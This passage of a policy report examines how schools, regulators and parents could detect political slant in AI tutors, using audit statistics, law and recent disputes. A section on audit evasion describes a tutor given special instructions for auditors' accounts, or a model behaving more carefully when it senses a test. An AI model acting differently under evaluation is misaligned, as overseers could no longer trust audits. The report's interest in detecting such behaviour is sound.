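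Halving the difference an audit needs to detect quadruples the number of conversations required, from 392 to 1,568 per group. Matching pupils across the two groups reduces the number. If the scores for the two conversations in each pair have a correlation of 0.5, 196 pairs are enough to detect the original difference.

These figures are for an average across topics, which can hide slants that cancel out. A tutor might favour the strikers in one lesson and gun owners in the next. Without matched pairs, checking each of 20 topics to the same standard would take 15,680 conversations. Even with a perfectly balanced tutor, about one of the 20 topics would look slanted by chance, so the auditors would need a stricter threshold and more conversations.

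Computers can easily generate that many conversations, but if four raters each spend ten minutes on each of 784 transcripts, the rating takes more than 520 hours of work. An AI judge would be much faster, but it may share the slant it is supposed to find. A reasonable compromise is to have people score a random sample and use the AI judge for the rest only if it agrees about equally well with left-leaning and right-leaning raters.

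### What a tutor does to students

An audit of a tutor's words can't show whether they change anyone's mind. Students may ignore a slanted explanation, and even a balanced one may shift opinions, as Fisher and colleagues' neutral assistant did. Measuring the effect on beliefs requires randomly assigning students to different tutors and surveying them months later.

The same formula gives the size of the trial. If the effect is 0.05 SD, the upper end of the estimate for an ordinary homework tutor, then s is 1 and d is 0.05, so each group needs about 6,270 students.

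That figure applies only if researchers assign each student separately. Schools usually adopt a tutor as a whole, and students at the same school share teachers and neighbours, so the hundredth student from one school adds less information than the first student from another. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of students surveyed per school and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between schools. If m is 100 and ρ is 5%, the sample has to be almost six times as large. The 5% is an assumption, and it could be higher where liberal and conservative families live in different towns.

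| True effect | Students per group, assigned one by one | Students per group, assigned by school | Schools per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,270 | 37,300 | 373 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 9,330 | 93 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 2,330 | 23 |
| 0.4 SD | 98 | 580 | 6 |

The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo covered 18 schools, and the Haryana trial covered 314. Even the Haryana trial had fewer than half of the total of 746 schools needed in the first row.

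Surveying students before the trial as well as after it would reduce the number of students needed. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, a trial that assigns students individually needs about half as many, or 3,200 per group.

Low use has the opposite effect, and a much larger one. If only 15% of the students with access use the tutor, the rest dilute the measured effect so much that the trial needs about 279,000 students per group. Researchers can't avoid this by surveying only the users, because students who choose to use a tutor differ from those who don't. Building the tutor into required lessons may not help much, judging by the Tennessee trial.

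Comparing students who have the tutor with students who have none would mix the effect of its slant with the effect of getting more help. A better trial would give some students the tutor as sold and others the same tutor with an added instruction to be balanced. No child would get a deliberately slanted tutor, and any difference in beliefs between the groups would come from the instruction.

In most school districts, the only practical way to check an ordinary homework tutor for slant is to audit what it says. A trial measuring a tutor's effect on students' beliefs makes more sense for a national programme such as El Salvador's, which has enough students for one.

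### Why a small pilot proves little

A district is more likely to try a tutor with 200 students and compare their answers to a few attitude questions with those of 200 other students. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, this pilot has about an 8% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it finds none, the company could truthfully report that its tutor had no significant effect on students' political views.

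The range of uncertainty would be more informative. Even if the two groups gave identical answers on average, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.2 standard deviations. That range includes shifts as large as most of those that followed China's new politics textbooks.

A pilot that does find an effect is also misleading. With 200 students per group, only a difference of about 0.2 SD or more counts as significant, so if the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant estimate would be at least four times too large. About one in eleven significant estimates would also point the wrong way. Small pilots are still worth running to check that children understand the survey and to collect real messages for auditing the tutor's words.

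### How a slant could escape an audit

Auditors usually start with a new account, while a child's account may hold years of conversations. A tutor that remembers those conversations could respond to a trait that no invented profile includes, such as how quickly a child gives up an argument. Auditors can give their invented pupils a few months of past homework, but this only partly solves the problem. The number of profiles also grows quickly, since just two ages, two family backgrounds, two levels of ability and two languages make 16 combinations.

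An update to an AI tutor can make an audit out of date the day after it ends. Apfel's *Study*, a September 2026 report for the education news site EdSurge, covers the nonprofit EdReports' review of AI features in teaching materials. EdReports' chief academic officer says that behind-the-scenes AI updates make it hard for schools to check whether a product works. Only one of the ten vendors in the review offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved educational outcomes. Vendors with so little evidence about learning are unlikely to have studied how their products affect students' beliefs.

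A contract could require the company to announce every update, but a school system could also run a small test each night. With 50 conversations per group, the test would detect a sudden change of about 0.3 on the slant score. It would miss a gradual drift but should catch an accident like the one that made Grok praise Hitler. The significance threshold would have to be stricter than 5%, or the test would raise a false alarm about every three weeks.

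A tutor may also behave differently during a test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut their pollution only while it lasted. A tutoring company could similarly give its tutor special instructions for auditors' accounts. The tutor's behaviour could also change without any dishonesty, because a model might answer more carefully than usual when a user who is supposedly fourteen spells perfectly and asks about abortion, guns and immigration in one afternoon. Auditors can reduce the risk by using ordinary school accounts, mixing in mathematics homework and comparing the results with a sample of real pupils' conversations.

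Disagreement among raters is harder to fix, since collecting more data won't resolve it. Suppose the two left-leaning raters give a transcript +0.2 and the two right-leaning raters give it −0.6. The average is −0.2, a slight lean to the left. If a third left-leaning rater who also gives +0.2 replaces one of the right-leaning raters, the average becomes zero. Auditors should therefore publish each side's scores separately and put most weight on slants that both sides see. Moral questions need a different panel, because two raters who vote for different parties may have the same views on religion or eating meat.

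### England's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for England, written mainly for developers and suppliers and last updated on 19 January. It is the most detailed official guidance cited here on AI products for schools. It says that products should record pupils' prompts and the replies, and that suppliers should test new versions for safety before release. Both the records and the tests would help an auditor look for slant, although the tests are meant to check safety.

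The standards come closest to addressing slant in a section on manipulation. It says products should not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies", including flattery, unjustified confidence, misleading the user and pressure to conform. A tutor that praised every child's opinion of the strike would break this standard. A tutor that gave a calm, accurate account but left out the wage dispute might not, unless an inspector counted the omission as misleading. The standards do not address political balance, even though English schools are legally required to provide it.

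### The EU's AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to uses of AI it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* lists four in education: admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education they should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

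Most tutors would be exempt from these duties even then. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, distinguish between assessment that counts towards a grade and feedback that helps a student improve. A learning assistant whose reports help teachers decide final grades would be high-risk, but a tutor that only gives feedback, or that students choose to use on their own, would not. The Act might cover a tutor that gives higher marks to essays that reach certain conclusions, if those marks count towards a grade. But the duties concern accuracy and risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and include no test of political balance.

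The high-risk list also includes AI intended to influence how people vote. An ordinary homework tutor isn't intended to do that, and most of its users are too young to vote. A tutor set up to promote a party to sixteen-year-olds in Austria, where they can vote, might be covered.

The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers any AI system, high-risk or not. It prohibits deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, when they seriously distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban is a poor fit for default slant. A child who comes to think worse of strikers has changed a belief, but not necessarily their behaviour, and significant harm would be hard to show. The ban could apply to an extreme case, such as a tutor that drew children into a violent movement.

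A separate ban on using AI to infer students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, may do more to limit personalized persuasion. It should stop a tutor from timing its arguments to a child's mood.

### American purchasing rules

Only the American federal rules explicitly address political slant. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to apply President Trump's order on neutral AI. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and users must have a way to report answers that break them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

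Agencies may also ask for the system prompt, any changes a reseller has made to the model, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, much like the matched questions described above. But these requests are optional, and the memo sets no pass mark. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

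The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since added its own rules. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that they took effect on 19 October. An earlier draft required contractors to ensure that a language model was "developed and monitored" in line with the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Continued monitoring would suit AI tutors because they change often.

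These federal rules should cover a tutor that the Pentagon buys for the schools it runs for military families, but they don't bind ordinary school districts. The US Department of Education has given districts little guidance on buying AI, according to Stateline. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported in 2025 that the department's AI guidelines did not directly address bias.

### A bias test before any contract

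In a Hechinger Report opinion piece published on 9 September, *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, Knox (2026) proposes that no school district should sign a contract for an AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children until the tool has passed a bias test. Evaluators would give the tool nearly identical pieces of student work, changing only the name and the signs of the student's background and way of speaking, and compare its responses. They would also examine which stereotypes it repeated and whose history it told in full. A tool that failed either part would be ineligible for a contract. Most districts already check a product's privacy protections before they buy it, and Knox would add the bias test to that check.

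Knox's concern is mainly race. She cites a study in which AI assistants for teachers recommended harsher approaches for struggling students whose names suggested they were Black, and another in which an AI grader gave Black students' essays lower scores than Asian students' essays, a gap that human graders had also shown. Her test would not cover political slant as such, though its question about whose history a tool tells would catch some of it. For example, a tutor that described the Seattle strike only from the mayor's side might fail.

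Evaluators could adapt the test by changing an essay's conclusion instead of the student's name. This is harder to do fairly. Any consistent difference in marks between names is a fault, but a conclusion can deserve a lower mark if the evidence for it is weaker. People of differing politics would first have to agree that the two essays were equally good.

A test before purchase also covers only the version on sale at the time. Knox's proposal would work better if the contract required the company to pass the test again after every major update, and let the district end the contract without penalty if the company failed.

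## What can parents and schools see and control?

Parents can open a textbook to see what it says about the Seattle General Strike, and the text is the same in every copy. An AI tutor writes a new answer for each child, depending on how she phrased the question, what she said earlier and which model the company is using that week. Parents and schools can often find out what a tutor told one child, but this would rarely reveal a gradual slant. Religious parents in the United States now have a strong right to take their children out of some lessons, though no court appears to have decided how that right applies to AI.

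*Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, an essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's publication The American Mind, points out that a model can change after parents have checked it. It proposes putting the same questions to every widely used school model once a year and publishing the results, which would give parents a common set of answers to consult. The essay is concerned only with left-wing slant. The test would work for slant in either direction, but a yearly test would miss most updates to the models.

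### What each tool would reveal

| Tool | What it shows or does | What it would reveal about gradual slant |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Every word of a child's chats | False claims and open argument, but rarely a small slant |
| Summaries | Topics, time spent and progress | Almost nothing, because they leave out the wording |
| Alerts | Signs that a child may be in danger | Nothing |
| Topic limits | Stop the tutor from discussing certain subjects | Nothing, and they can add a slant by omission |
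| Teacher dashboards | Chats and progress for a whole class | The most, if a teacher has time to compare chats |
| Opt-outs | Remove the tutor or a lesson | Nothing, but they end the child's exposure to it |

Transcripts seem the most useful of these for a parent, but one child's chats are too small a sample. Suppose a mother scores her son's conversations on the auditors' scale from −2 to +2, and the tutor leans left by 0.1. If the scores have a spread of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the number she needs for an 80% chance of detecting the lean is

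(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 / 0.1)² = 196 conversations

If he discusses a disputed subject with the tutor once a week during a 36-week school year, that will take her more than five years. She would also have to score every conversation fairly. She would probably fail to detect a sycophantic tutor, because she would agree with it.

Parents could do much better by pooling their evidence. If 196 families each contributed one conversation, with the names removed, they could run the same test in a week. A teacher's dashboard already collects a class's chats, but at the rate of use in the Tennessee trial, a teacher with 120 students would have 204 chats to read each week, which would take more than three hours at a minute each. An automatic summary would save most of that time, but it could hide a slant, because "learned about the causes of the strike" would accurately describe either one-sided account.

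ChatGPT, which far more teenagers use than any dedicated tutor, gives parents less to read. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, manage saved memories and turn on study mode, but can't read the chats. Limiting memory is probably the most useful of these settings for reducing personalized persuasion. OpenAI's *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish edition of its page on parental controls, explains that OpenAI expanded its safety alerts in July 2026 but doesn't intend them to cover political discussion. This is sensible, since an alert every time a teenager mentioned an election would be intrusive and wouldn't show whether ChatGPT's answers were slanted.

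There appear to be no published figures on how many parents read their children's chats with an AI tutor, but data on similar tools suggests that few do. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* cites a survey in which almost half of parents were not using the controls they already had for various digital media. Use may be far lower when controls require a linked account. In January 2024, Snapchat's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of its roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's.

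Many parents don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and about three in ten parents weren't sure.

### The right to see a child's records

Under the US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a school must let parents inspect their child's education records within 45 days of a request, until the child turns 18. These include records that a company keeps for the school, so saved chats with a school's AI tutor probably count. But parents can see only their own child's records, so they can't compare the tutor's answers to different children. The act also doesn't generally require schools to keep records, although a school can't destroy one that a parent has already asked to see.

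The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lets parents review and delete the personal information that an online service has collected from their children under 13. When a school signs up a whole class, regulators have long allowed the school to consent for the parents, so a parent may not know the account exists. The act does not give parents a right to read a fifteen-year-old's chats on a private ChatGPT account.

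NEA (2025), the largest American teachers' union, notes that parents can also inspect the curriculum on request. Under federal law, this right covers instructional material in any format except tests. A school can't show parents an AI tutor's future replies, but it could show them the tutor's instructions and course material. Whether the law requires this is untested.

In England, parents of pupils at schools maintained by local authorities can see their child's educational record within 15 school days of asking. But the general right to see personal data belongs to the child.

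Privacy rules can make slant harder to find. The American Mind essay calls for parents to have an absolute right to delete a child's data, and many privacy campaigners want companies to delete chats quickly. Both policies would protect children from leaks and from a tutor that stores too much about them, but they would also destroy the conversations an auditor needs. A school could instead keep a random sample of chats with the names removed. In a note for a New York University law journal, Yeseul Do argues that AI regulation concentrates on privacy and neglects other risks in education. Most of the disputes described below fit that argument.

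### From Pierce to the storybooks

American parents' rights over schooling rest on a few Supreme Court cases. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Court struck down an Oregon law that required children to attend public schools. The Court wrote that a child is "not the mere creature of the State", a line that Education Next's *Parents Win Key Supreme Court Test in Mahmoud v. Taylor* calls famous. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade because high school would have interfered with their religious upbringing.

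Parents have not always had much say over particular lessons. In 1987, a federal appeals court ruled against Christian parents in Tennessee who objected to a series of reading textbooks. The court reasoned that reading about other beliefs did not force their children to accept them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) changed this. Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender characters into its elementary schools. It initially let parents opt out but stopped, partly because so many had asked. Parents sued, and the Court ruled 6–3 that they would probably win and that, until the case ended, the county must notify them before using the books and let them have their children excused. Under the ruling, a school burdens parents' religious freedom if it requires lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass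 on. The school must then allow opt-outs unless it has a compelling reason not to.

The answer depends on the family's beliefs, the child's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or pressures children to agree. The Court paid close attention to the replies the county had suggested to teachers. For example, if a child said that someone born a girl can't be a boy, the teacher could reply that the comment was hurtful.

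### What the ruling could mean for a tutor

A tutor's written instructions are much like the county's suggested answers. The U.S. Supreme Court did not make the parents wait to see what happened in a classroom, because the county had already said how teachers should use the books. Parents could make the same argument about a tutor if its instructions were to correct children's religious views. The Court also thought parents could not realistically rely on young children to report what they had heard, which is a good argument for giving parents of young children access to transcripts.

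Default slant is a harder case because there are no instructions to cite as evidence. The California Department of Education's non-binding guidance, *Supreme Court Decision in Mahmoud v. Taylor*, interprets the ruling as covering material that a school has "reason to know" will interfere with a child's religious development. A school can't know what a tutor will write next, but it would have better reason to know after an audit had found a slant, so this interpretation could discourage schools from doing audits. A legislature could avoid this problem by making audits compulsory.

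Schools would also have to work out how to notify parents. According to a legal commentary from Lapis (2026), the ruling does not specify when or how to give notice, or whether children who opt out need another lesson. The ACLU of Massachusetts advises schools that they don't have to warn all parents in advance. But it also describes a case in which a court ordered the Lexington district to give a kindergartener's father copies of the LGBTQ-related materials it planned to use, so that he could say which ones he objected to. The order applies only to that father, and only while his case continues. With an AI tutor, the district could give him the course material, the tutor's instructions and some sample answers in advance, but not the actual replies his child would read.

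Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that notice and opt-outs for every lesson would impose "impossible administrative burdens on schools", as Religion News Service reported. An AI tutor could make opt-outs much easier. Montgomery County argued that opt-outs disrupted classes and could stigmatise some students, but a tutor can skip a topic with one child without her classmates noticing. A school that used AI tutors would therefore find it harder to argue that opt-outs were impractical.

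The ruling would still do nothing about most of the slants discussed in this report. It protects religious objections, so parents who think a tutor is unfair to trade unions can't use it to take their child out of the lesson. It applies to public schools, not to a chatbot at home, and the Court suggested that it might treat lessons for high school students differently. Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor L. Joe Dunman, who asks whether the right has any practical limit and what courts should do when a child's parents disagree. The second problem would come up quickly if divorced parents wanted different settings for a tutor.

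### The child's side

Dunman also asks whether children have any say about religion while parents and schools fight over them. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, gives them some say. Article 14 protects a child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It also recognises parents' right to guide her in a way that fits her "evolving capacities", so they should have less control when she is sixteen than when she is six. Article 16 protects her from arbitrary interference with her privacy. In 2021, the UN committee that oversees the convention said that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate, and urged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate children's thoughts and beliefs.

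American policy puts more weight on parents. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to "empower parents" to monitor their children's use of AI, according to *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation (Tutor and Butcher, 2026).

Monitoring can harm the child. A fourteen-year-old in a strict religious family may want to ask a tutor whether God exists, but won't if her parents receive every transcript. For a child who is gay or whose parents are violent, the consequences could be much worse than a missed conversation.

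Parents can check for slant without reading their child's messages. A company could publish the tutor's instructions and give parents their own account, set to the child's grade, so they could ask the tutor about evolution or abortion themselves. Neither would show how the tutor responds to what it has stored about their child, so parents of young children would still have reason to read some chats. For teenagers, these measures seem a better default than giving parents full transcripts.

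Some philosophers think children also need protection from their parents' plans for them. In 1980, Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a "right to an open future". She can't yet choose her own religion or career, but adults can take that choice away by closing off the alternatives before she grows up. Justice William Douglas had raised a similar concern in *Yoder*, dissenting in part because the Court had not asked two of the three Amish children what they wanted.

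The philosopher Claudia Mills objected that no upbringing can keep every future open. Years of serious religious practice rule out some ways of life, but so do years without any, and a child who samples ten religions for a week each understands none of them. Her objection makes it hard to demand that a tutor keep all options equally attractive, but it is compatible with the weaker demand that a child know other views exist and be able to ask about them.

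### When parents choose the slant

Companies could let parents choose a tutor's values. The American Mind essay argues that families should be able to pick schools whose AI tools match their beliefs, and predicts that some companies will build right-leaning or religious models.

There are good reasons to let families customize AI tutors. Parents know things about their child that an AI lab doesn't, and a tutor that respects a family's faith is less likely to provoke backlash. Customization also divides power. If thousands of families choose different slants, those slants partly cancel out across the country, as independent teachers' slants would.

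But a child with a customized tutor may lose one of the few voices that would have disagreed with her parents. Suppose half of families chose a tutor that moved their children 0.2 SD to the left, and half chose one that moved them 0.2 SD to the right. The average opinion would stay the same, but the gap between the two groups would grow by 0.4 SD, or about 11 points on a 100-point scale.

A government would struggle to forbid parents from customizing a tutor at home, because they can already teach their children what they like there, and *Pierce* protects their choice of a private religious school. A tutoring company could still let parents choose the examples, the religious background and the age at which the tutor discusses sex, while preventing them from making it deny settled facts or claim that everyone agrees on a disputed question. It could also show the child that her parents have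 changed the tutor. Public schools have less freedom than parents, because a school that gave each child a tutor that taught her family's religion as true would probably violate the constitutional ban on establishing a religion.

### New Mexico's reading tutor

Parents may have little control when a state adopts an AI tutor. Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026) reports that New Mexico required all public schools to use Amira, an AI reading program, from kindergarten to second grade starting in 2025–26. Children read aloud to Amira in assessments, dyslexia screenings and weekly tutoring sessions, and it recorded their voices. The New Mexico Public Education Department told schools in its *Assessment and Accountability Program Requirements Memorandum* (2025) that parents could not opt out of required assessments. The state had no law on AI in schools and introduced Amira separately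 from its other AI policies, according to the Legislative Education Study Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* (2026).

Most of the opposition came a year later. *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (Robbins, 2026) reported that Santa Fe announced on 30 July 2026 that it would pause Amira, and that Los Alamos also rejected the requirement. The Los Alamos superintendent told the state that she couldn't fully answer parents who asked where the recordings were, who could hear them and whether the company used them to train its AI. Amira Learning's *Amira Data Privacy* says that districts control the data and that parents can listen to their child's recordings, though this helps little if parents don't know the recordings exist.

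Jesse Jones reported that parents in Albuquerque collected nearly 800 signatures against Amira and complained that the district's opt-out form did not mention AI. The district kept Amira but promised to record less and delete more, according to KUNM's *THURS* (2026). The state then let districts use a different assessment with its approval. *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026) reported that 18 of the 189 districts and charter schools had done so by 1 September, and that 35 lawmakers wanted the state to require parents' consent in future.

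The state has since proposed a privacy rule, but it would not apply to existing contracts, according to *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* (Willis, 2026). It may therefore do little for the children already using Amira.

The dispute concerned privacy and accuracy, not beliefs. The state says that Amira's assessment doesn't converse with children or generate content, which would leave it little room for a political slant. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* quotes a New Mexico mother who noticed a teaching mistake at home. Her daughter had trouble reading the word "usually", but Amira spent time on its meaning, which the girl already knew. A parent sitting beside a child can quickly spot a mistake like that, but a slight slant in a history tutor would be harder to notice because no single answer would be wrong.

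Critics of the campaign include Casap, who argues in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that bans could deprive young children of early help with reading, in a state that has been under a court order since 2018 to serve its most disadvantaged students better. This argument is strong for a reading program with little room for slant, but weaker for a tutor that discusses history and politics.

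### Moratoriums and Microsoft's contract terms

Parents have had more success in large cities. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes how Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother, joined other parents in 2025 to demand a moratorium on AI in New York City's classrooms. In September 2026, the city announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that elementary and middle school students use themselves. Los Angeles then announced broad restrictions for students of all ages.

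A moratorium prevents a school's tutor from influencing young children while researchers collect better evidence. New York's moratorium applies to the ages researchers know least about. It doesn't affect the chatbots that children use at home, where teachers can't read the chats.

A week after the Los Angeles announcement, Microsoft agreed to contract terms written by the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union. Districts can add them to existing contracts. The terms forbid the company to train AI on student data or offer companion-style chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. Microsoft must report data breaches within 72 hours, and a district can end the contract and seek damages if the company breaks the terms. Anthropic has since adopted the same terms. On 2 December, Microsoft also published a plain-language parents' guide to the AI tools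 its school customers use.

None of the terms Keierleber describes address political or moral slant. The ban on companion-style chatbots comes closest, because lonely children may spend the most time with a tutor that acts like a friend. Districts can enforce the standards in court, so Clancy's description of them as "a giant nothingburger" seems too harsh, but only about two dozen of America's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest by December. A district that wanted protection against slant could add its own terms, such as notice of every model update and access for auditors.

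Districts may also find that a right to refuse an AI tutor is much less useful when the same company supplies their schools' other software. Google told districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they turned off its AI features, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

### Teachers and lessons about AI

Schools can reduce a tutor's influence without detecting its slant. For example, they can have teachers mark essays on disputed questions, so the tutor can't reward one conclusion over another. Teachers can also discuss a subject in class after students study it with the tutor. Since people conform much less when even one other person dissents, a single lesson that presents the other side of the strike might undo much of the tutor's influence. This would not help if the teacher and the tutor lean the same way.

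Schools could also teach students about AI. In the experiments, warnings about biased chatbots reduced persuasion somewhat, but the participants were adults who usually received the warning minutes before the conversation. A study of ordinary classes offers some evidence that teenagers can learn to check what they read. In 2022, Sam Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford reported on six 50-minute lessons that taught high school students to leave an unfamiliar website and look it up in other sources. The 271 students who took the lessons became better at judging online sources than 228 similar students who did not. The researchers did not assign classes at random, and they measured skill, not resistance to persuasion.

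The same habit would be useful with a tutor, but harder to apply. A student can look up who runs a website, but a tutor's answer usually has no author to investigate. Teachers could instead have each student ask the tutor why the Seattle workers went on strike, then have the class compare the replies with each other and with a textbook. Comparing thirty replies would show students how much the wording of a question matters. If every reply left out the mayor's fear of revolution, students might notice the omission when they checked the textbook.
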